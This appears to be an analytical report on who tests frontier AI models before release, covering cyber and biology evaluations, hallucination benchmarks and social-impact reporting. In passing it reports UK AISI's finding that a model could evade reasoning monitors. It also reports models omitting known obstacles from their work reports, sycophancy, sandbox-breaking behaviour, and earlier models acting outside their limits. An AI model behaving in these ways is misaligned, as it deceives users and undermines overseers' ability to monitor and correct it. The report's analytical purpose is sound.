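The headline figure of 100% depends on these choices. If Gray Swan's entry goes into a new column for the security of users, the share in the first four columns falls from 12 of 12 to 11 of 12, or 92%. If the four red-teaming organisations go under harmful content instead, the share is 8 of 12, or 67%. Making both changes gives 7 of 12, or 58%, and also leaving out the three groups of advisers gives 4 of 9, or 44%. The columns for manipulation, ordinary errors and social impacts remain empty in every case.

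The tally also gives every entry the same weight, so a survey of 14 experts counts as much as OpenAI's whole account of SecureBio's work, which included several knowledge tests, practical tasks in computational biology and a review of the safeguards. The table marks that work only as "result given", though the results were mixed. Astra set SecureBio's record on virology troubleshooting, with 57.8%, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and clearly worse on another test, by 61.6% to 67.6%. On a task to reproduce published AI models for biology, a version without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69%.

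UK AISI's single entry also covers two different pieces of work. Besides running the simulations, UK AISI measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol could. It also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI concluded that these abilities could enable Astra to evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so. It said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

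### What Irregular's test found

Irregular's evaluation is a good example of what an outside test of a dangerous capability can produce. It used three collections of tasks. The largest, FrontierCyber, contains 226 challenges based on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has a verifiable goal, such as gaining access to something the model should not be able to reach. The testers do not plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal, so the model may have to find a weakness nobody knew about.

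Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%). The comparison is more informative than either score alone because Irregular ran both models on the same version of the collection. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor at this kind of work, but its score can't be used to estimate how much of the software in use it could break into, because nobody knows what share of real systems the challenges represent.

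Irregular groups the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Human experts and models may find different things difficult, or the groups of challenges may differ in other ways. The zero for elite challenges offers limited reassurance because there were only seven. A model with an independent 10% chance of solving each one would fail all seven almost half the time.

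CyScenarioBench, one of the other two collections, has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an attack, carry it out in several stages and recover when something fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The third collection has 22 shorter tasks, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. On the tasks about avoiding detection, it scored 52%, barely above its predecessor's 51%. These detailed results help defenders because they suggest which defences have weakened and which have not.

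During the tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system and a common browser, and in a modern mobile phone. Irregular says it is reporting them to the organisations responsible and leaves out technical details because the flaws may still exist in systems people use. It also notes that the testers had switched off one of the browser's normal protections, so an attacker would need a further flaw to take over an ordinary installation.

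Irregular judges overall that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", although the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI states whether the safeguards were on during this testing. They were probably off or reduced, because in OpenAI's own tests the version with standard safeguards completed only 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration attack. Irregular's findings are therefore a good reason to take the safeguards seriously, but they give little information about how well the safeguards work.

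### Releases from other developers

Other release reports are harder to tally because unnamed "evaluators" in five fields could be from one organisation or ten. The table below gives a selection of outside tests from four releases by three other developers, so a risk that does not appear there may still have had an outside tester.

| Release | Outsider | Column | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyberattack | Result given |
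| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Outside testers | Weapons; cyberattack; manipulation | A section on each in Google's safety report |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Unnamed evaluators | Weapons; cyberattack; AI research; deception; harmful content | Result given for each |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Unnamed evaluators | Deception | Mentioned only |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Unnamed evaluators | Refusals, mainly on catastrophic risks | Mentioned only |

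In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports an outside test by UK AISI on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can safely stage attacks. Anthropic also reports results on CyScenarioBench, one of the benchmarks Irregular used on Astra, but lists them separately from the external testing, so Irregular has no entry for Claude Opus 5. Each entry applies only to the release for which the developer reported it, so UK AISI's test of Claude Opus 5 is not evidence that anyone outside Anthropic tested its successor, Claude Opus 5.5.

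The section titles in Google's safety report on Argon identify three risks but don't show how many outsiders examined each one. The report's general section on independent testing could cover other risks.

The picture for Gemini 3 Pro is clearer if each field counts as one entry. Four of the five entries, or 80%, fall in the first four columns. The fifth, a 75,000-prompt test on extremism and harms to democracy, goes under harmful content, though moving it to manipulation would not change the share. This test is one of the few cases in these releases where outsiders clearly looked beyond the first four columns. Google's outside testers also examined radiological and nuclear weapons, which have no separate column among the eight, so that work goes in the first column.

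xAI's two entries for Grok 4.20 show how a vague description can make a tally useless. Depending on whether the test of refusals goes under weapons and hacking or under harmful content, the share in the first four columns is either 100% or 50%.

A handful of releases cannot establish a general pattern, but a broader study found a similar one. In a January 2026 paper on auditing frontier AI developers, Miles Brundage and co-authors found that assessments using non-public information focus on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks. Most of Astra's outside testers had non-public information or access. The four red-teaming organisations, for example, could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. The paper's list matches the columns where Astra has entries, except for nuclear risk, for which Astra's card names no outside tester. The list omits AI research, which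 is also the only severe risk in OpenAI's framework for which Astra had no outside test.

The finding by Brundage and co-authors concerns only outsiders whom developers give access to non-public information. In release reports, "outside testing" usually refers to the work of this smaller group. Academics and journalists can test a released model with an ordinary account, and their work covers many more subjects.

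### How a threshold leads to a test

This concentration arises partly because developers set capability levels in their safety frameworks and need evidence about whether a new model has reached them. Astra's hacking rating is an example.

OpenAI's framework puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

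Under these definitions, many tests don't count as evidence. A written exam on computer security, for example, would not show whether a model meets either condition. OpenAI retired two older sets of hacking tasks because models did so well on them that the scores were no longer very informative. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

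To judge the first condition, OpenAI needed tests on real software with undiscovered flaws. FrontierCyber provides these, and the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench resemble the second condition. OpenAI does not explain how it chose Irregular, but the tests fit the definitions closely. OpenAI also had its own experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system, and told them to supervise the model but give it no ideas.

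Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's staff saw Astra break into both of theirs. Because the Critical level refers to well-protected systems, the outside result alone would probably have left the rating open. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which under its framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company.

Thresholds also explain the biological entries in Astra's tally. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, meaning it might give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. The Critical level concerns help for an expert developing a new one. OpenAI says it is difficult to decide what test score should indicate the Critical level, so it surveyed the 14 experts. It held the two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for future models that might cross that threshold.

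If frameworks influence outside testing, developers with different frameworks should have outsiders test different things, and there is some evidence of this. Google DeepMind says its framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google reports outside testing of manipulation for Argon. OpenAI assessed Astra in only three categories, which did not include manipulation, and reports no outside testing of manipulation for that model.

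In other cases, the reported outside testing leaves out risks in the developer's own framework. xAI assesses manipulation under its framework, but the outside work it describes for Grok 4.20 concerns refusals and deception. OpenAI's framework includes AI self-improvement, but Astra had no outside test for it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the company to test for a risk without outsiders, since it provides for outside involvement only "where required or appropriate".

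Recent incidents can also prompt a test, whether or not a framework names the risk. UK AISI designed its supply-chain test after models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. OpenAI tightened its controls and wrote new tests after some of its earlier models acted outside their limits in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident may help explain why two outside organisations examined Astra for misalignment, although misalignment is not one of the three categories in which OpenAI rates a model's capability.

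### Scarce expertise and severe consequences

Developers also rely on outsiders for knowledge they lack, most clearly in biology. SecureBio gave its virology questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged only 22.1%. Few people can write such questions or judge the answers, and even fewer work for an AI company. Laboratory data can be just as hard to obtain. OpenAI used unpublished results from scientific collaborators for its three new tests of advanced biological design, partly because a model cannot have memorised them. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons and some other subjects is classified, so a government institute may be the only outsider able to test a model properly.

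Scarce expertise is a weaker explanation for outside testing of hacking. OpenAI has its own security experts, and their tests of Astra went further than Irregular's in at least one respect. An outside team can still bring different methods and targets, and its results do not depend only on the developer's word. Those advantages would apply equally to a test of legal or medical answers, for which outside experts are much easier to find. Scarce expertise therefore explains why developers need help with weapons, but not why they seek so little independent testing of everyday subjects.

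The most persuasive reason is the harm that a single failure could cause. The hacking scenarios OpenAI considers include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. A developer cannot wait for the first such event to learn that its safeguards were too weak, whereas for harmful content it can rely partly on correction after release. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring those content categories after release and adjusts its safeguards when necessary.

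Secrecy makes outside testing before release more valuable for severe risks. OpenAI does not publish its detailed biological scenarios, because they might help an attacker, or give the public a version of Astra that never refuses, so only people with special access can check this part of its work. By contrast, anyone with an account can ask the released model about a medicine or a tax rule and check the answer. A developer with a limited budget for outside testers could reasonably spend it first on risks that nobody else can check.

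Testing the same severe risks each time also has practical advantages. Irregular and SecureBio already have sets of tasks they can run on a new model and compare with its predecessor. OpenAI says its longstanding relationships with red-teaming organisations let them become familiar with its policies and refine their attacks. These practices make each test quicker and easier to interpret, but they also make it more likely that the same testers will return with the same questions.

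These reasons justify giving severe risks priority, but other failures may still matter. A wrong answer about a medicine harms at most a few people, but a model with many users may give many such answers before anyone notices a pattern.

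## Wrong facts, bad advice and other ordinary errors

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names no outsider who checked the model for wrong facts, bad advice, invented sources or botched tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test for some of these errors themselves and publish results. Outside researchers also study these errors, but usually in products already in public use, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results appear.

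### What the developers measure

OpenAI gives one chapter of Astra's card to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The chapter starts on page 19, and the next one starts on page 20. A much longer chapter, from page 43 to page 70, covers whether people could catch the model misbehaving by watching its reasoning.

The hallucination chapter has one test, which uses the old conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, most clearly at the fastest settings, where the model does little reasoning. OpenAI charts the rates but gives no figures in the text.

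This is a sensible way to find questions that real people ask and models get wrong. But users can only flag errors they notice. Someone who believes an invented court case or a wrong dose has no reason to complain, so the test probably underrepresents the errors that mislead people most. OpenAI also doesn't say which earlier models the conversations came from. If some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would be unfair to Sol, because the test would include questions chosen because Sol got them wrong.

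OpenAI kept this as the only test under the hallucinations heading in two later documents: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on its cheaper models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Accuracy gets more attention as a selling point than as a safety issue. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI claims state-of-the-art performance in professional work, factuality and coding, with a section on each. None of the seven points in OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is about wrong facts. The closest is the sixth, on damage the model might do by accident while browsing or working in office software.

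OpenAI reports more figures on health. HealthBench is a public benchmark that awards points when an answer to a health question meets set criteria, and HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians might ask. OpenAI gives Astra 64.7 out of 100 on the professional version, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 58.3 on the original, up from 57.0. A correct answer can miss points for leaving something out, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35.3% of the answers were wrong.

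Long answers tend to score better because they have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On the professional version of HealthBench, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which took about 3.5 points off its raw score of 68.2. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is now close to the point where differences between top models are mostly noise.

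The card's alignment chapter covers botched tasks. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Under the default rules for asking users to confirm actions, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended in an outcome such as leaked data or an unauthorised payment, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate for unauthorised transactions alone was 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates are probably higher than in normal office use.

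OpenAI also tested whether its models report their failures. In one test, it gave a model a question that required a web search, but the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers left out the problem ten times as often as Astra's.

Progress on this kind of honesty has been uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on November 17, 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model might fail to open one of three spreadsheets, add up the other two, and deliver the total without mentioning the missing one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz also describes outside evaluations of the new models, on biology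 by SecureBio, Sequitur Research and two experts, and on hacking by UK AISI and Irregular.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three sets of factual questions that the model had to answer without web search. On 100Q-Hard, a set Anthropic wrote, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Anthropic's main measure is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, so wrong guesses lower a model's score. The questions are deliberately hard, and a user with web search would probably see fewer errors.

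The outside testing that Anthropic highlights for its newer models concerns severe risks. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites METR's tests in support of the company's judgment about automated AI research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers of the next version, in a passage about unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations. Anthropic does mention everyday quality in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), where it writes that "testers" found the models communicate more clearly than their predecessors, but it doesn't identify them. Clearer answers also aren't necessarily more accurate, and a clearly written wrong answer may be more convincing than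 a muddled one.

Google listed hallucinations among the known limitations of Gemini 3 Pro in its November 2025 model card. It also reported that the model scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google's researchers adapted from an OpenAI benchmark. Google therefore both chose the questions and ran the test, although other developers also use this set.

Outside companies write some of the tests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes AA-AnalystAgent, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which a model must find figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This is a useful measure of reliability, because someone who asks a question only once can't know whether they got a good attempt. The model's average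 accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once.

IBTimes UK also describes a legal benchmark that carries Harvey's name and is scored unusually strictly. On the main measure, work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. A law firm would want the actual rates, because the claim would be true whether the models passed 5% and 2% of the time or 90% and 40%.

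| Release | Test | Result | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Errors that users had flagged | Fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol | None reported, apart from the users |
| GPT-6 Astra | HealthBench | 58.3, up from 57.0 | Physicians wrote the scoring criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tasks in office software | 3.0% unwanted outcomes, down from 8.0% | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AA-AnalystAgent | 62.5% right on all five attempts | Artificial Analysis created the test |
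| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% right, 27% wrong | None reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | None reported |

### What outsiders have found in released products

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest independent studies of wrong answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

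The 45% figure counts answers with significant problems, which could include crediting a true statement to the wrong website, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini did worst by a wide margin, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because it handled sources poorly. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers. But experienced journalists who knew the subjects judged the answers, and no developer decided what to publish.

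The broadcasters collected the answers in late spring 2025, so the results describe products from that time. Google DeepMind's list of model cards shows three newer flagship models: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. The study doesn't measure how often Argon gets the news wrong, but it does show that four widely used products had reached the public with faults that a panel of journalists could find by asking ordinary questions.

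A University of Oxford trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found a different kind of failure. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

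When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Participants often left out important symptoms. The models also tended to offer several possibilities, and people did not always pick the right one.

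The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But the gap is so large that a high score on medical questions is poor evidence that patients will make better decisions. The HealthBench scores in Astra's card don't measure this gap, because no real patient describes symptoms or acts on the answer in that test.

Evidence on the models of late 2026 is thinner. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT still invents sources and forgets instructions in long conversations, even after OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all its users in October 2026. On long conversations, the article cites a study of 18 models that became less reliable as the input got longer, but notes that the models were older. It also cites a user's complaint that ChatGPT repeated a mistake after admitting it, but warns that one complaint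 proves little.

OpenAI's own figures also show that models still have trouble following instructions. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports that, in OpenAI's testing, GPT-6.2 followed instructions on 78.1% of especially difficult prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. It still failed on more than a fifth of them. TechRadar's writer then asked the model to plan five dinners on a budget of $65 and changed one of the requirements halfway through, which the model handled well. This was an independent test of a very recent model, but a single meal plan can't show how often the model fails.

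### What the clinicians did

OpenAI's critics should give it credit for getting substantial outside help with health. To build HealthBench, which it published in May 2025, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote the criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might award points for telling a user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for recommending an unsafe treatment. A language model then applies the criteria to each answer, so OpenAI can score a new model without calling the physicians back.

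The physicians' criteria for a good answer have more authority than ones OpenAI's engineers could have written alone. But the physicians finished them more than a year before Astra's release, so they did not examine Astra. OpenAI ran the test itself and did not correct Astra's distorted scores until 19 days after launch. HealthBench is public, so an outside team could have rerun it before launch and might well have caught the mistake.

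In October 2025 OpenAI reported that other clinicians, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors, had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Some wrote ideal answers or advised on the rules the model should follow. Others rated the model's answers, which was much closer to outside testing. They compared more than 1,800 answers from an updated GPT-5 and earlier models, and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Such answers are hard to judge, and any two clinicians agreed on a rating only 71% to 77% of the time.

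This work is the clearest exception to the pattern in Astra's tally, because named professions judged a model that the public was using and OpenAI published the result. But OpenAI used the same programme to shape the model's answers and to judge them, so any blind spot the clinicians shared would affect both the training and the ratings. A second group with no part in the training would have given stronger evidence.

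Anthropic has sought similar advice from the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. This is also help with design, so it doesn't count as a test of any particular Claude model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists civil society groups alongside research laboratories and government institutes as Google's outside partners. It doesn't explain what each group tests, so the list doesn't show whether anyone checks ordinary answers.

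### The case for leaving ordinary errors to others

Developers could defend their priorities by arguing that ordinary errors depend on how people use a model. A hospital may connect it to patient records, a student may ask it for a summary, and a news reader may use it with a search tool that returns poor sources. The broadcasters' study tested whole products, and some of the errors it found probably came from the search results. An outsider who spent three days testing a checkpoint without a search tool would not have seen those errors.

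The Oxford trial supports this argument, since the models did far better alone than with people. But the developers' own tests have the same weakness. If errors depend on use, a developer should want tests with real users. Google has already reported one for biological risk, Panoplia Laboratories' trial with novices. An outside team could run a similar trial with patients or people filling in tax returns, and would not need to switch off any safeguards.

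Another defence is that public benchmarks already measure ordinary errors. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) offers some support for this. It sorted 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks into the categories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine "propensities", tendencies such as making things up. Human experts first classified a sample of 597 questions. The language model that agreed most closely with the experts then classified the full set.

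The questions mostly concerned everyday failures. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and 17.2% concerned discriminatory bias. These figures add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several categories. Out of nearly 195,000 questions, the researchers found only 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research.

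These figures are almost the reverse of Astra's tally, in which all twelve entries concerned severe risks. The contrast is partly due to the choice of benchmarks. None of the six is a specialist test of hacking or weapons, although such tests exist, including the ones SecureBio and Irregular run. The contrast may also reflect a reasonable division of labour, with public benchmarks covering ordinary errors and invited outsiders covering the rest.

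The coverage of hallucination is also shallower than the totals suggest. More than four-fifths of the questions in that category come from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. The researchers counted these as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, though a wrong answer isn't necessarily an invented one. Only 738 questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out falsehoods. The researchers add that the benchmarks do not test for hallucination in long conversations or in high-stakes fields such as medical and legal advice. HealthBench and Harvey's legal test now fill part of that gap, though neither was in the sample.

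Benchmarks have other weaknesses that affect every subject. The European Commission (2025) summarised a review that gives nine reasons for caution, including that many benchmarks don't measure what they are said to measure. A model may also have seen public questions in training. The double-blind method that Isaac and colleagues describe would help with this problem, and would suit tests of ordinary facts at least as well as tests of dangerous knowledge. An outside body could keep several thousand confidential questions on medicine, law and current events, and run them on every flagship model before launch.

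The amount of grading required is a more serious objection. A developer may add a safeguard after an outsider finds a single dangerous capability, but a single wrong answer about a tax deadline changes very little. To be useful, a tester has to measure an error rate, and low rates take many answers to measure. By a standard calculation, distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.8% takes roughly 35,000 graded answers from each model. Few outside teams could check that many by hand, which is why developers rely on automatic graders and deliberately difficult questions. A smaller outside study could still look for clusters of serious mistakes, for instance in advice on drug interactions, and the developer could fix those before launch.

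Developers can also argue that customers will find and report ordinary errors after launch. This sometimes works quickly. According to Engadget, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that the model had become too flattering and even endorsed bad ideas. Users could recognise the flattery, and OpenAI could return to the older version.

The same episode shows why complaints are an unreliable safeguard. OpenAI later explained that it had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can favor agreeable answers. Users had in effect helped cause the problem that other users later reported. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and a small user trial looked good. The problem has also been hard to remove, and OpenAI was still adjusting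 GPT-6 to reduce flattery in October 2026. Wrong facts are harder for users to report than flattery, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer and so can't tell if the reply is wrong.

The last defence is that outside experts are scarce and should work on the gravest risks. Their assignments follow that logic. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Few organisations can do this work, and it would be a waste to have METR check everyday answers such as recipes instead.

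But physicians who review answers about medicines would not otherwise be testing for sabotage. OpenAI found 262 physicians for HealthBench and more than 170 clinicians for its work on distress, so it can recruit such experts. The limits are more likely to be money, time before a launch, and the staff needed to give outsiders secure access. Those limits could justify keeping an outside test of ordinary errors small, but they are a weaker reason for having none.

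### Frequency and severity

Rare disasters and common mistakes are hard to compare because even a low error rate can produce a huge number of mistakes. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them asked one factual question a week and the model got 1% of the answers wrong, it would give about 12 million wrong answers a week.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true rate depends on what counts as one error. Aigazine, a website that summarised OpenAI's figures for the older GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of the model's individual claims were incorrect but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response can contain many claims. At 5.8%, the same 1.2 billion questions would produce about 70 million faulty answers a week. Newer models probably do better, and many people ask far more than one question,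 so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

None of these totals measures harm. Most wrong answers probably concern minor matters, such as a film's release year, and many users will notice the error or never act on it. Some would have found the same wrong information elsewhere. A few may take the wrong dose or miss a court deadline. Estimating harm would require knowing how many people act on a wrong answer and how badly it hurts them.

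Whether ordinary errors or a rare disaster would cause greater losses depends on how often wrong answers lead to harm, as some invented numbers show. If one wrong answer in 10,000 led someone to lose $1,000, the 12 million errors would cause 1,200 such losses a week, or about $62 million a year. If a model had a 1% chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that cost $5 billion, the expected loss would be slightly less, at $50 million a year. But if only one wrong answer in 100,000 led to a loss, ordinary errors would cost about $6 million a year, much less than the expected loss from the cyberattack. Neither estimate includes deaths or accounts for the possibility that a society may recover more easily from many small losses than from one huge one.

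This kind of sum also leaves out how much testing could reduce each harm. An outside test that halved a rare but terrible risk might prevent more harm than one that cut everyday errors by 1%, even if everyday errors do more harm in total. Error rates are the easiest of these quantities to estimate before launch. Measuring how often people act on wrong answers requires user studies, such as the Oxford trial, which take longer than the weeks most outside testers get.

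## Bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs

Someone who knows the subject can spot an ordinary error in a model's answer, but some social impacts never appear in the answers. A researcher can check whether a model rates two job applications differently because of the applicants' names, but can't learn from its answers how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned.

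In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made what they call the first comprehensive analysis of who reports on these matters. They examined 186 release reports from more than 50 developers, along with 248 later sources. Outsiders wrote 211 of these, and developers wrote 17 about their own models. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside their rivals', and the researchers counted the results for the rivals' models as third-party. They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

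### Seven dimensions, scored from 0 to 3

The study divides social impacts into seven dimensions. For each one, the table shows what share of the 186 release reports addressed it and how many third-party results the researchers found. A paper that tests ten models for bias counts as ten results.

| Dimension | Example | Release reports that address it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Linking a job to one sex | 33% | 465 |
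| Sensitive content | Hate speech, culturally offensive images | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse answers in some languages | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | Electricity use, carbon emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | Repeating personal details from training data | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | The cost of training and running a model | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and well-being of people who label data | 8% | 0 |

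Bias in a model, such as describing every nurse as a woman, is easy to confuse with unequal performance, such as giving worse medical advice in Bengali than in English.

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A report gets 0 if it has nothing on the subject and 1 if it has only a vague statement that the developer checks for it. It gets 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, and 3 if it also explains the method well enough for a reader to understand the result. For environmental and financial costs, a report can get 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, from which someone could estimate the cost.

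Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85.4%. They differed by more than one point on only 3.8%, so disagreement between scorers is unlikely to explain the large differences in the results.

The next table shows the average scores of four large developers, with the number of releases in brackets.

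| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy | Environment | Financial costs | Labour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Google (15) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

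Anthropic's nine releases earned 11 of a possible 27 points on bias, an average of 1.22. Its privacy average is 0.11 because one release earned a single point for a vague mention and the other eight earned nothing. It scored zero on both environment and labour because it reported nothing that counted on either subject in any of the nine releases. The final figure, 0.51, is the average of the seven columns in Anthropic's row.

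Google's average of 1.30 is the highest of any developer in the study, but it is less than half the maximum and closer to the score for a vague mention than to the score for a concrete result.

### What developers and outsiders reported

Across all dimensions, developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77 for detail, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the gap because omissions lower only the developers' average. A developer's release report that leaves out privacy gets a 0 for privacy, while an academic paper that leaves it out gets no privacy score.

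A fairer comparison uses the study's tables, in which release reports alone average about 0.56. This suggests that the 0.77 includes results developers published after launch. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7. Developers therefore skip most dimensions and usually give less detail than outsiders on those they do address.

The choice of sources also favors outside testers. Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, and peer reviewers expect authors to explain their methods. A careless outside test that never passed peer review would not lower the third-party average.

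The researchers also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the year, the country, the type of organisation and whether the model's weights were open. The odds of a higher score were still roughly 9 to 100 times lower for developers' own reports than for third-party ones, depending on the dimension. This estimate again counts omissions as zeros, so it doesn't separate topics that developers left out from those they reported in little detail. It covers six of the seven dimensions because there were no third-party results on labour.

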